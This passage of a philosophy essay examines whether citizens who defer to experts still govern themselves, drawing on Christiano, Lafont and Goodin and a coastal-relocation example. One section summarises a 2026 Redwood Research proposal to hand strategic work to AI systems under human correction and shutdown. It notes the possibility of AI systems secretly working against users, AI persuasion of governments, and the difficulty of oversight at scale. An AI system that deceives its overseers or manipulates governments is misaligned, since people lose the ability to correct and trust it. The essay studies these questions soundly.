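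He adapts a case of a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who believes everything her doctor tells her about the disease and the available treatments. The doctor recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, and warns that the chemotherapy will cause months of severe discomfort. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. If she suspects that the doctor has considered only how to minimise the medical risk, she has a good reason not to follow the recommendation, even though she still accepts the facts.

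According to Bennett, a patient needs good reason to believe that her doctor has good reason to think the recommendation fits *her* values. The doctor doesn't need to share those values. The same goes for public advice. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a low-paid service worker could accept the epidemiologists' forecasts and still suspect that advice to work from home suited people with office jobs better than people like him.

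Anderson's assessments of honesty and responsibility still help here. If an adviser at a press conference ignores evidence that masks matter less outdoors and keeps telling people to wear them everywhere, listeners have reason to distrust the advice. But credentials in epidemiology are weak evidence that someone understands the priorities of a dying patient or a religious minority. Agreement among experts can even count against their advice. A citizen who feels shut out of the educated class may take the agreement as a sign that the experts share a way of life he doesn't.

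One could object that values affect factual claims too. An epidemiologist building a model has to decide whether overestimating the spread of a virus would be worse than underestimating it, so believing her forecast may already require some confidence in her values. Bennett accepts this but points out that people can agree with the caution behind a forecast and still reject the policy recommendation that officials base on it.

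In version A, the panel published a forecast and left the choice to a referendum, so the voters mostly needed epistemic trust. If the panel had also told them to move, the voters would have needed some reason to think that hydrologists and economists understood what the harbour towns were worth to the people living there.

### What voters do with shortcuts

Few voters make anything like Anderson's assessments before an election. They are more likely to use a shortcut, such as finding out who supports a measure. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, tested whether this is good enough by surveying California voters who faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform.

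The measures appeared on the ballot in 1988 and mainly concerned car insurance. Neither major party had backed any of them, so party loyalty gave voters little guidance. The insurance industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign, some of it through groups that looked like consumer organisations. The survey tested voters' knowledge of what the measures contained and which ones the industry supported. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the votes of badly informed people and those of well-informed people who also knew the industry's position.

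| Measure | Badly informed, but knew the industry's position | Badly informed, and did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 |

Knowing where the industry stood helped badly informed voters vote much more like well-informed ones, though the size of the effect depends on how knowledge is scored. By the original score, badly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed ones. But that score gave people points for leaving wrong answers blank, so someone guessing at random would have counted as well informed almost half the time. If one counts only the answers people marked, and subtracts one for each wrong answer, the gap from well-informed voters is 3 to 8 points for badly informed voters who knew the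 industry's position and 11 to 36 points for those who didn't.

To use this shortcut, voters only needed to know that insurers wanted something different from what they wanted. They didn't need to think the insurers were experts, or even honest. The figures compare badly informed voters with well-informed ones, not with the best choice, so they don't show that anyone voted wisely. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991) had already shown that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can vote for the option that leads to the result they like least, which gives wealthy interests a way to manipulate the outcome. For example, an insurer that campaigns under the name of a consumer group is trying to hide the information voters need to use the shortcut.

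Larry Bartels's *Uninformed Votes* (1996) used surveys from six US presidential elections, from 1972 to 1992, to estimate how each voter would have voted if fully informed, based on the votes of well-informed people with similar social characteristics. Voters did better than chance, but the probability of their voting for a given candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points on average. These errors didn't cancel out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. The estimates assume that an uninformed farmer who learned more would vote like an informed farmer, which may not be true, since informed farmers may differ from uninformed ones in other ways.

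Richard Lau and David Redlawsk observed shortcuts more directly in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (2001). They ran mock presidential campaigns on a computer and recorded which information people chose to look at. They counted a vote as correct if it matched the choice the person would have made with full information, given her own values. Almost everyone used shortcuts at times, including party labels, endorsements, polls and the candidates' appearance. Shortcuts generally made a correct vote more likely for people who knew a lot about politics and less likely for people who knew little.

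These findings are compatible with Lupia's. The voters he studied had a simple cue about a group with an obvious interest in the outcome, whereas a candidate's looks or poll standing are poor guides to what he would do in office. A person needs some political knowledge to tell a useful cue from a useless one. For the coastal voters, a useful cue might be that a construction firm hoping to build the walls is paying for the campaign against moving. But none of these studies measured how well voters choose between scientific experts, so they bear on premise 1 only indirectly.

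### Citizens with five days to decide

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review gives 24 citizens five days to study a ballot measure, which is time most voters lack. Organisers select the panel at random from across the state, in a way meant to reflect its population. The panel questions advocates and experts and then writes a one-page statement, which the state prints in the guide it mails to every registered voter's household. Rountree (2021), in *Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation*, analysed recordings and transcripts of two panels from 2012. One considered a measure to allow private casinos, and the other considered ending a tax refund for corporations, known as the kicker, and spending the money on schools.

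On the first day, both panels listed qualities of reliable information, and being unbiased was among the first they named. But as the work went on, they relied mainly on what Rountree calls verifiability. A claim seemed strong to them if somebody could check it against a document, a countable figure or a reputable source, even if nobody did.

Sometimes this worked well. Opponents of the casino measure said that the state's agreements with Native American tribes ruled out private casinos. Panel members asked to see this in writing, and a state official supplied an example of an agreement. The panel concluded that it set out what would happen if Oregon allowed private casinos but didn't promise that the state never would. Tribal advocates objected, but the panel kept to its reading.

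The panels were surprisingly willing to hear from biased witnesses. Members of the kicker panel agreed that a possible witness from the Oregon Education Association was very biased, but some still argued for calling her because she knew about school budgets and they had heard little from her side. Anderson and Goldman treat a conflict of interest as a reason for distrust. But these panels had advocates on both sides to point out each other's mistakes, so hearing from interested parties was perhaps less risky for them than for a voter reading alone.

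The panelists did worse with predictions. Each side in the casino debate brought an economist, and the two gave conflicting forecasts. One panelist described such figures as a "scientific wild-assed guess". The panel's first key finding was that economists disagreed about the long-term effects. The panel also changed "would" to "could" in a sentence saying that private casinos would reduce the tribal casinos' revenue. It also found that the state lottery received about 65 cents of every dollar of revenue from its own video terminals and would receive 25 cents of every dollar from private casinos. Members discussed adding that the casinos would need to take in about two and a half times as much to make up for lost terminal revenue, but left this out because it depended on assumptions about how far gamblers would switch to the casinos.

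Some of this caution was probably justified, since the long-term effects may have been uncertain. But Rountree worries that panels neglect questions about causes because they prefer documents and figures, and that outlier experts could exploit this to manufacture a controversy. The forecast that sea walls will fail in a few decades is also a claim about causes. If opponents of the move hired one hydrologist to say that the walls would hold, a panel like Oregon's might tell voters that the experts disagree, even if every other hydrologist agreed with the forecast. We can't tell how likely that is from two panels on economic questions.

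Even so, the panels can help voters who have no time for any of this. Rountree cites earlier research that found reading a panel's statement improved people's knowledge more than reading the official summary or the arguments that campaigners paid to print. These readers are still deferring, but to fellow citizens who spent a week questioning both sides.

### When the precedent carries weight

Pointing to practice isn't enough to defend premise 1. Citizens rely on experts all the time, and hardly anyone thinks this makes drug-safety laws illegitimate, but this shows only that people accept the laws. Such acceptance is legitimacy in Max Weber's descriptive sense. It doesn't establish that the state is entitled to enforce the laws, or that they are the citizens' own.

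An American who dismissed climate science in 2010 because a radio host called it a hoax was also deferring. If any deference were good enough, a climate policy based on the host's word would have the same standing as one based on the word of 32 national academies. Few defenders of premise 1 would accept that. The country that moves its capital on an astrologer's advice may still be responsible for its mistake, but it is not a precedent for premise 2, according to which *warranted* trust is part of what makes people authors. Trust is warranted only if the source is reliable and people trust it for reasons related to its reliability.

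It is unclear how much of ordinary politics meets this condition. Anderson ties legitimacy to what citizens are able to do, so she could say that a vote is no less legitimate when many voters never used their ability. That is plausible, since a patient who had every chance to read the consent form but didn't has normally still consented. But an unused ability doesn't give voters warranted trust, so it may be enough for legitimacy but not for authorship as premise 2 describes it.

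Not every voter has to check the experts. A woman on the coast might back the move because her party does, while the party follows the panel and would stop if outside hydrologists exposed a serious error. Her trust then depends indirectly on the panel's reliability, although she has never looked up anyone's credentials. For voters' trust to be more than luck, support for the move must be such that it would have fallen if the panel had been incompetent or dishonest. In version A, voters had a fair chance of hearing about such failings, because some hydrologists can follow the models and a parliamentary committee can question the panel. If they would have voted the same way regardless, they were just lucky in their experts, as Lovett's graduate was lucky in her horoscope.

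## Leaving the means to experts and keeping the choice of aims

In the referendum, the coastal voters had to choose between walls and relocation, two ways of dealing with storms, but they didn't know enough about storms to compare them. Perhaps they should instead have decided what they wanted for the coast and left people who understand storms to work out how to achieve it. This would be a division of cognitive labour, in which different people master different questions and rely on each other for the rest. The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed such a division for democracy as a whole in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and developed it in a chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012).

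### Who decides what

Christiano divides the work this way because citizens lack time, not because they lack talent. They have jobs and families, and understanding legislation is a full-time job. The economist Anthony Downs had argued that voters have no selfish reason to try, because becoming informed takes effort and one vote hardly ever changes the result. Christiano thinks that even a citizen with a strong sense of duty couldn't keep up with every issue.

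He therefore leaves citizens to choose society's basic aims, by which he means "all the non-instrumental values and the trade-offs between those values". A non-instrumental value is something people want for its own sake, such as safety or fairness. Parties assemble packages of aims, citizens vote for the package they prefer, and legislators bargain over the differences. Experts and officials then look for laws and policies that would achieve the resulting aims. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017) gives trade as an example: voters don't know enough to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist one, but they could still say how much they care about cheap goods compared with secure jobs.

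Christiano thinks everyone should have an equal vote on aims but no vote on theories, because people come to understand their own values and interests through everyday life, which doesn't teach them economics. He also argues, in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), that people disagree too much about values to have any public standard of moral expertise. If the state gave some citizens more say over aims, it would publicly favour their interests. Scientific theories can also reflect the interests of the people who develop them, but he thinks they do so much less.

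Suppose the coastal country holds no referendum. Instead, a party wins an election with a promise to "protect lives at reasonable cost". The panel and the ministries then compare the options and decide to move the towns. Nobody voted for the move, but Christiano would say that citizens are still "in the driver's seat" as long as experts and politicians faithfully pursue the aims the citizens chose.

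He writes about control and equality, not authorship, but his scheme suggests how people could author a policy without understanding the means. A couple might ask an architect for a house with a ground-floor bedroom because one of their parents can't climb stairs. They have decided something important about the house even if they know nothing about beams. They understand what they asked for and why, and the house has that bedroom because they asked. Likewise, citizens' choice of aims would help to cause the policy, as Lovett and Zuehl require, whereas nobody's choice of aims went into the deity's perfect laws.

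Leaving the means to experts while citizens choose the aims is a compromise between the two sides of the argument about comprehension. In Christiano's view, citizens can rely on trust and control for the means, as premise 2 allows, but need to understand the aims.

### How experts constrain policy without ruling

Most decision-makers in this scheme are not experts, so they might ignore what experts know. Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón think this already happens. They point out that most Americans support minimum wages and trade protection, which they say economists have shown to be harmful. Christiano replies that economists disagree a good deal about both.

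He wants experts to rule out theories that have no substantial support in their field. Politicians may then act on any remaining theory, even if they can't give a good reason for preferring it to the others. A minister planning for storm surges could choose between two respected models, but she couldn't base her plan on a theory that every hydrologist rejects. Her decision would be consistent with good science even if she didn't know what made the science good.

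This works only if experts are honest and politicians respect the filter. Christiano relies partly on what he calls overlapping understanding. A hydrologist can explain much of a flood model to a coastal engineer, who knows some hydrology. The engineer can explain the parts that matter for building to a town planner, and the planner can explain them to a legislator or a journalist. Some content is lost at each step, often including what someone would need to choose between rival models. But the engineer understands enough to catch some of the hydrologist's mistakes, and the planner can catch some of the engineer's. Hardwig's chain of trust had no such checks, because B might understand none of A's evidence.

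Opposing parties and interest groups also employ their own experts, who have a motive to expose the other side's bad forecasts. When a bad forecast is exposed, scientists lose their reputation, advisers lose their access to ministers, and parties lose elections. Christiano adds solidarity, which makes people more willing to pursue each other's aims when they share a background or political outlook. For example, a fishermen's union needs to watch the oceanographer it hires less closely if she grew up in a harbour town.

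He claims only that a democracy *can* work like this, and says the evidence even for that is incomplete. He accepts that parties can decay into organisations for handing out favours, and that existing parties and associations don't adequately represent every part of society. So citizens of actual democracies can't assume that they are in charge just because they vote on aims.

### Value judgments hidden in the means

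Experts may be unable to work out the means without making value judgments. Richard Rudner argued for this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

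Suppose the panel has to publish a list of towns that the sea will make uninhabitable. It could mistakenly leave off a doomed town or include one that would have survived. If the first mistake is four times as bad as the second, and a town has probability *p* of being doomed, the expected harm of leaving it off is 4*p* and the expected harm of including it is 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is 20%, so the panel should list every town with a higher risk. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%. A town with a 30% risk would be listed in the first case but not the second, although the hydrology is the same.

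Publishing the 30% and letting citizens or their representatives choose the cut-off would be an improvement, but it wouldn't remove all the value judgments. In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) uses studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that scientists also have to consider the consequences of error in the internal stages of their research. The coastal modellers, for example, might have to decide whether to include a doubtful nineteenth-century flood record that could raise the town's estimated risk from 30% to 40%. Critics of Rudner's conclusion, which Torsten Wilholt also prominently defends, answer that scientists only have to decide what to believe, and that values matter only when somebody decides how to act. But a panel that advises a government can't easily separate the two, since it knows that officials will act on the number it reports.

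Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, defend a more modest separation. When a government regulates a toxin, somebody has to decide which harms count, how much it matters who suffers them, and how many studies are enough to establish an effect. These decisions involve values, but once somebody has made them, measuring the harm is a fairly technical task. Facts and values are often mixed, but that doesn't mean nobody can tell them apart. Holst and Molander suggest rules requiring experts to base their conclusions on explicit arguments and publish the background material, so that others can examine both.

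The value judgments can remain, as long as experts can find the important ones and say what difference they make. The panel in version A could run its model with and without the old flood record and publish both results. In version B, the engineers could count the false alarms and missed floods in the AI system's short-range forecasts. But they couldn't find the step where the system gave the doubtful record more or less weight, so citizens couldn't ask them to redo it with different priorities.

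### Learning what an aim costs

A different objection is that people judge an end partly by what it takes to reach it, as John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), so they don't choose their aims first and then look for means. He borrowed a comic story from Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and afterwards burn down a house whenever they want roast pork. Dewey says this would not be absurd if an end had its value regardless of the means. Henry Richardson similarly argues in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that laws often state vague or conflicting aims, so the officials who implement them have to work out what the aims are as well as how to achieve them.

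"Protect lives at reasonable cost" is an aim of this kind. It seems complete as long as everyone expects sea walls to hold, because the country can then protect its people and keep its towns. The forecast reveals a conflict that the promise never mentioned. Suppose there are twelve towns, and the panel compares three plans over fifty years:

| Plan | Expected deaths | Public cost | Towns left in place |
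|---|---|---|---|
| Wall all twelve | 900 | 50 billion | 12 |
| Wall the three on the highest ground and move the rest | 70 | 42 billion | 3 |
| Move all twelve | 50 | 40 billion | 0 |

Moving all twelve towns has the fewest expected deaths and the lowest cost, so it is the best plan under the promise as worded. But some voters would pay 2 billion more, and accept 20 more expected deaths over fifty years, to keep three of the towns. Others would be appalled. The disagreement is about a trade-off between values, so by Christiano's definition it concerns a basic aim and citizens should settle it. Yet they couldn't have settled it before the forecast showed that saving lives would mean losing towns.

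A voter who wants to know which aim she is choosing therefore has to learn about consequences more than once. She needs to know that two things she wants now conflict, roughly how much of one she must give up to get more of the other, and who would lose. An aim that seemed to be about risk in general may look different if the nine towns that move are fishing towns and the three that stay are resorts. She needs to learn all this before the state does anything it can't undo, such as demolishing the old harbour.

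She does not need to know at any of these points *why* storms would overtop the walls. Knowing the outcomes is enough, as it is for Lovett's condition. But the need to learn them is a problem for a simple version of Christiano's scheme, in which citizens state their aims at an election and the experts then take over.

Christiano's own version, in his 2015 replies to critics, is more complex. He says that aims must be reasonably determinate and that citizens must decide on trade-offs when aims conflict, while experts must find out which trade-offs are unavoidable. Citizens debate aims over many years and can vote out governments whose results they dislike. So the panel could report that the aims about lives and towns conflict, and the voters could revise them.

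This takes up some of the time that the division of labour was supposed to save citizens. They could probably spare it for a plan that would move a dozen towns, but not for every building regulation. For most policies, officials have to notice when a conflict is serious enough to bring back to voters. To do that well, they need a good idea of what voters would care about.

### Who draws up the options

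Even when the question comes back to the voters, someone has to word it. A framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions of the same choice lead people to decide differently. A plan under which 99 of every 100 residents survive may sound better than a plan under which one in 100 dies. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, argues that Christiano's scheme doesn't deal adequately with framing effects. Leaving the technical work to experts helps citizens who can't judge hydrology, but framing can also distort how citizens express their values, which is the task Christiano leaves to them.

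Ivanković thinks a theory of democracy should count "choice architects", people who know how presentation affects decisions, among its experts. These architects could perhaps present the plans in a way that distorts the vote less, but they could also use their knowledge to get the result they want. Christiano agrees that framing can threaten the heart of democratic decision-making. He replies that public debate between opponents gives people fewer chances to manipulate voters, though he admits that this point needs much more work. On the coast, one campaign would talk about the survivors and the other about the dead, and many voters would hear both.

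Competition helps less when nobody mentions an option. An official who read "protect lives at reasonable cost" literally might see no reason to publish the plan that keeps three towns, since it is worse on both lives and cost. Voters would then choose between twelve walls and none, and might never learn that they could have kept part of the coast. Jeffrey's *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion* offers a partial remedy. She goes further than Christiano because she would let expert institutions issue binding directives within their field, but only directives that leave citizens several options they can act on. Citizens would keep some of the choice, although the experts would still decide which options to include.

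### What citizens need to know about their experts

Christiano's 2012 scheme required that the mechanisms in fact keep experts reliable and faithful to citizens' aims, but not that citizens have any particular reason to believe this. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, objects that this asks citizens to trust blindly and to obey decisions that aren't theirs in the relevant sense. She asks citizens and policy-makers to have evidence that the experts and the mechanisms deserve trust, such as an institution's reputation or signs that rivals check its work. This is a second-order assessment of the whole system as well as of individual experts, and it doesn't require citizens to learn the science.

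Christiano accepted this. He had resisted the requirement because he thought citizens would need some of the experts' own knowledge to meet it. Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that the mechanisms which keep experts honest can also inform everyone else. If a party relies on discredited science, rival experts have a reason to say so in public, and citizens can hear these "alarm bells" without understanding the science. If they hear none, they can be reasonably confident that the advice isn't seriously deficient.

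How much citizens should trust a forecast that draws no criticism depends on how reliably critics catch flawed ones. Suppose that 10% of the forecasts a government relies on are seriously flawed, and that critics never criticize a sound one. If critics catch 90% of the flawed forecasts, only about 1% of the uncriticized forecasts are flawed. If they catch only 20%, about 8% are, so citizens have little more reason to trust an uncriticized forecast than any other.

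An alarm can also fail because everyone who might raise it shares the same mistake. In the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, Mansbridge and colleagues describe this as group-think on the scale of institutions. Their example is the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, when no institution took up the good arguments against the policy. Even a working alarm would not satisfy the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who thinks citizens keep control only if they have reason to expect that decisions will match those they would make themselves if informed.

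### Dividing the work between humans and AI

The Redwood Research proposal, which Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny published in February 2026, applies a similar division to AI. AI systems would make strategic decisions and do virtually all the work of building safer and more capable successors and dealing with other serious risks. They would have to accept correction and shutdown by humans, who would keep the choices about values, including how to govern the Earth in the long run. Greenblatt and Stastny see this as a plan for people who have run out of time. They think deferring in a rush would be hugely risky, and they would much prefer more time for safety work. They mostly assume that the systems aren't secretly working against their users, and they treat that possibility as a separate problem.

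The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect. If they were aligned, wise and competent enough, they would make their successors better in these respects, and those successors would do the same. Greenblatt and Stastny call this range of good enough starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but say it is unclear how it works and how hard it would be to get into. They tentatively guess that, from a good starting point, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a modest head start, perhaps a month.

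They say humans couldn't effectively check the work of improving later deference, because it is open-ended and conceptually difficult. The scale would make checking even harder, since they imagine thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working for months, each perhaps 50 times as fast as a person.

Christiano's mechanisms would be much weaker under these conditions. Overlapping understanding requires somebody who can follow part of the expert's work and pass it on, but Greenblatt and Stastny expect that humans might have too little context to notice or resolve problems. Humans could still impose sanctions by correcting the systems or shutting them down, but they would need to know when to do so, and the warning might have to come from other AI systems.

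The proposal also does not leave all the value judgments to humans. Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that some of the delegated tasks would involve many of them. One example is how persuasive an AI system should be allowed to be when it lobbies a government for safety measures, and whether that should change if a rival system is already using superhuman persuasion.

The delegated work includes deciding when to build more capable systems, which raises a similar problem. Greenblatt and Stastny remark that if progress were already slow, the case for slowing it much further would depend on how one weighs humanity's future against the lives of people who would die in the meantime. That is a trade-off between basic values, so on Christiano's scheme citizens should make it.

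The best defence of the proposal is that it is meant to keep humans' options open. People wouldn't have to state all their aims in advance, because the systems would try to leave the big choices for them to make later. On the coast, this would mean putting off the demolition of the harbour until the voters had seen all three plans. This works well for choices that can wait, but waiting has drawbacks, and somebody has to judge which options people would most want to keep.

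The coastal voters learned from the panel that saving lives conflicted with keeping the fishing towns, and other hydrologists could have told them if the panel hadn't. Now suppose that only an AI system can foresee the conflict. Even if it never lies, it has to choose which few of the thousands of consequences it can predict are worth people's attention, and this requires a good sense of what they value. If it chooses well, people can still decide for themselves, like a patient whose doctor has explained what each treatment would mean for her life. If it leaves out the loss of the towns, people can still vote on the aim, but without knowing what it would involve.

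Humans could keep the final say over aims and still need the AI system's help to understand them. Humans would need warranted trust in the system's account of what is at stake, as well as in its choice of means, for the aims to be their own. Greenblatt and Stastny also consider a more cautious arrangement, in which humans make the highest-level strategic decisions and AI systems only advise them. They say it isn't clear that this arrangement would work with systems that are notably less aligned or less wise.

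## When deference leaves citizens in control and when it does not

Under Premise 2, people count as authors of a policy if they have warranted trust in their advisers and control over the result. Cristina Lafont thinks citizens who are free to refuse advice and reverse policies could still fail to govern themselves, because they might have no idea whether they would have made the decisions they go along with. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she criticises proposals that expect citizens to defer "blindly". Several critics objected to that word, and in her replies she distinguishes three meanings of it.

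### Three ways to defer blindly

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) calls deference politically blind when a person has no reason to expect that whoever she defers to will decide as she would if she had the relevant information and thought about the matter. What she would decide depends on her interests, values and policy aims. Lafont's example is a voter who chooses between candidates by tossing a coin. Her deference is blind even if the winner turns out to agree with her about everything, because she had no reason to expect that agreement.

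Deference is reflectively blind when a person has no reason for deferring to one agent rather than another. Someone who believes a hydrologist because hydrologists study floods isn't blind in this way. Herzog, in *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, seems to mean this kind of blindness when she says that deferring to technical experts isn't blind, since experts by definition know more about their subject. She worries more about how citizens can recognise the experts, and what they should do when two camps of experts recommend different climate strategies.

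Finally, deference is informationally blind when the person knows nothing about the issue. A woman who knows nothing about pensions may vote on a pension reform as her union recommends because the union has defended people in her position for years. She is blind only in this sense. Her neighbour, who has read everything about the reform but votes by tossing a coin, is well informed but blind in the other two senses.

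Lafont argues that citizens can be informationally blind and still govern themselves, as long as they are not politically blind. The woman who follows her union may be mistaken about it, but "being wrong is not the same as being blind". So ignorance alone does not rule out authorship, which is what premise 2 requires.

Lafont (2020) applies this to science in *A militant defence of democracy*, a reply to other critics. A decision can be legitimate even if citizens don't know the science behind it, provided that the priorities behind it are theirs. The people who decide must therefore know what citizens care about. A central bank may set interest rates, for example, but citizens must first have settled how much they want to avoid unemployment and inflation.

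Premise 2 has a gap because having good reason to think a source is reliable rules out reflective blindness but not political blindness. Like Bennett's cancer patient, people can believe an adviser's facts and still doubt that the recommendation fits their values. Lafont points out that the political theorist Mark Warren uses "warranted trust" more strictly, to mean trust based on a prior judgment that the agent's interests or values align with one's own. Premise 2 needs something like Warren's meaning whenever the adviser recommends a policy as well as describing its effects.

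Lafont sets a low standard for deference that isn't blind. Voters who dislike every candidate and pick the least bad one have only a weak reason to expect decisions they would agree with, but she doesn't count them as deferring blindly. She is describing the point at which self-government fails, and she leaves open how much stronger a reason a good democracy should offer.

### The dictator one can dismiss

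The political scientist Jane Mansbridge thinks citizens can knowingly hand decisions to institutions outside their immediate control, such as supreme courts and central banks, because they have learned that they sometimes achieve their own goals better that way. She doesn't regard their deference as blind if they authorised the institution, can monitor it and can take its powers back. She treats an institution's democratic legitimacy as a matter of degree, depending partly on how democratically people adopted it and how easily they can contest what it does.

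Lafont answers that people can freely choose to defer blindly. Someone's choice to accept whatever another person decides does not help them predict those decisions. If free consent were enough, citizens who authorised a dictator to make every political decision would be living in a democracy, so long as they could revoke the authorisation later.

This argument is persuasive about consent but less so about revocation. Suppose citizens vote every year on whether to keep the dictator. He has a motive to avoid decisions they would hate, and they have some reason to expect decisions they can live with. By Lafont's test, they might not be politically blind. But the threat of dismissal works only if citizens can tell when he has decided badly, and dismissal comes too late for decisions that can't be undone. A ruler who decides everything, including what people hear about his decisions, has little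 to fear from the vote. Mansbridge's courts and central banks have narrower powers, and they operate among newspapers, opposition parties and elected governments that can alert citizens to bad decisions.

Having reason to expect agreement isn't enough either. Suppose a king shares his subjects' values so fully that they can confidently expect his decrees to match what they would choose. They aren't politically blind, but they have no say, and their position is close to that of the country ruled by the deity's perfect algorithm. Thomas Christiano's *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* (2020) argues, in discussing self-government and blind deference, that there is a difficulty at the heart of Lafont's approach. Lafont's reply, *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020), distinguishes democratic self-government from kinds of self-determination that supposedly don't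 require democracy. It presents the absence of blind deference as a minimal, necessary condition, which leaves room to say that the king's subjects lack something else, namely a part in making the decisions.

### Contesting a decision

Citizens can also control a decision by contesting it, which means demanding that somebody justify or change it. Mansbridge and the political theorist Robert Goodin both notice how much Lafont relies on this. She requires institutions through which citizens can challenge laws they find unacceptable, but not that every citizen agree that every law is reasonable. Goodin asks how this differs from what she criticises, since people who lose a challenge still have to live with a decision they reject.

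Lafont replies that under the institutions she defends, the losers never have to accept a decision about fundamental rights as legitimate merely because a majority made it. They can go to court, where the size of the majority doesn't settle the question. Goodin thinks this is little consolation if the court rules against them. Lafont answers that the losers at least learn the reasons for the ruling, and can later attack those reasons and reopen the debate. A secret ballot would show them only how many people disagreed with them. Her book gives the example of Ireland, where a court ruling against same-sex marriage helped start a public debate, and a referendum eventually changed the law.

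Citizens' ability to contest policy matters even when they have agreed on an aim and left the means to experts. Lafont, in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, accepts Christiano's division between aims and means for ordinary policy goals but doesn't think it covers rights. An efficient means can still violate someone's rights. If the coastal government found that it could move the towns fastest by evicting residents without compensation, that plan would serve the voters' aim very well. Citizens could object without understanding hydrology, but they would need to know about the plan and have somewhere to take their objection.

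### Probably right, or what I would choose

Goodin thinks deference isn't blind when it rests on a person's own critical judgment of how far her values and beliefs agree with those of the person she defers to. He doesn't think an opportunity to contest decisions is what makes the difference. For example, a passenger on a sinking ship has her own reasons for following the captain's orders, since she does so partly because she wants an orderly evacuation and judges that the captain is best placed to organise one.

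His most useful example comes from Australia, where organisers held a Deliberative Poll before the 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answer questions, discuss the issue and hear from experts, and then answer the questions again. Many participants arrived wanting the people to elect the president directly. They opposed having a two-thirds vote of Parliament choose the president, which they called a "politician's republic". After the discussions, a huge proportion of them had changed sides. They had realised that only political parties could run a nationwide campaign, so a direct election was more likely to produce a party politician. No party had ever held two-thirds of Parliament, so a president chosen there would need support from several parties.

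An Australian who had stayed at home could see on television that people who started with her opinion had changed their minds once they were informed. Because they had started where she did, she would have a good reason to expect their informed judgment to match hers. She could reasonably conclude that she would probably have changed her mind too, and follow them in updating her view.

This doesn't justify following the majority of such a group. Suppose an assembly of 100 people studies the relocation of the coastal towns and ends up 60 to 40 in favour, but 15 of its 20 members from fishing families are against it. A fisherman has some reason to think the 15 share his priorities but no particular reason to think the 60 do. Still, 20 people are a small sample, and they may differ from him in other ways. Goodin accepts Lafont's point that the majority may contain nobody like oneself. He even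 allows that his Australian viewer is perhaps better described as being informed by the poll than as deferring to it.

Ordinary people seem to care about this kind of likeness. Lafont discusses a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, in which respondents were more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's decision, whether or not they favoured it, if they saw the members as like them. Respondents wanted the assembly to include not just ordinary citizens but some who resembled them in whatever respect mattered to the issue. As Lafont says, such findings show what people regard as legitimate but can't establish what is legitimate.

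Goodin and Lafont disagree about two cases involving majority rule. In one, a citizen defers to the majority because she accepts a proof by Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. For example, three people vote on many proposals, and each person is equally likely to be for or against each proposal, independently of the others. Under majority rule, a member loses only when both of the others oppose her, so she gets her way 75% of the time. She gets her way 62.5% of the time if proposals need all three votes to pass, and 50% of the time if one of the other members decides alone.

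Goodin and Lafont agree that a citizen who defers because she expects the results to match her own views more often is not deferring blindly. Lafont adds that counting how many votes go people's way is a poor guide to what they want, since most would rather lose ten votes on parking than one on their basic freedoms.

In the other case, a citizen has read Estlund and become convinced that majorities are the most likely to reach *correct* decisions. Goodin says she isn't deferring blindly either, because she values correctness and has good reason to expect it. Lafont disagrees, because the citizen has agreed to obey a correct decision even if it goes against everything she cares about. She has a reason to defer, so her deference isn't reflectively blind, but it is politically blind.

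The disagreement is therefore about whether a reason to think a decision is probably right can substitute for a reason to think it is what one would choose. The answer depends on whether the question is about facts or about what to do. Goodin adds that correctness matters at least on central questions of fact, and there the two kinds of reason are nearly the same. If the walls will fail, a properly informed voter would believe that they will, so an adviser who is probably right about the walls probably also says what she would think if informed. On questions about what to do, the two kinds of reason can differ. Even if there is a correct answer about how much money and risk an old harbour town is worth, a voter who studied the matter carefully might still reject it.

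Lafont gives a further argument that people can't make a decision their own merely because it is likely to be correct. They have to fit it in with their other beliefs and values. Suppose a majority decides that gene editing of human embryos is permissible. The reason could be that the technique is harmless, or that its benefits outweigh serious risks. Someone who accepts the decision only because it is probably correct doesn't know which reason to adopt, so she can't tell what else she is committed to or which of her other beliefs she has to give up.

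Lafont's argument about gene editing seems to require more comprehension than her own account of informational blindness does. The woman who followed her union on pensions doesn't know why its position is right either, yet Lafont says she is still governing herself. Lafont could answer that the woman has reason to think she would accept the union's reasons. In Lafont's view, people become alienated even from good decisions if they can't tell whether they could endorse the reasons behind them. But having reason to think she would accept the union's reasons still falls short of knowing what they are.

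### People who do not trust the adviser

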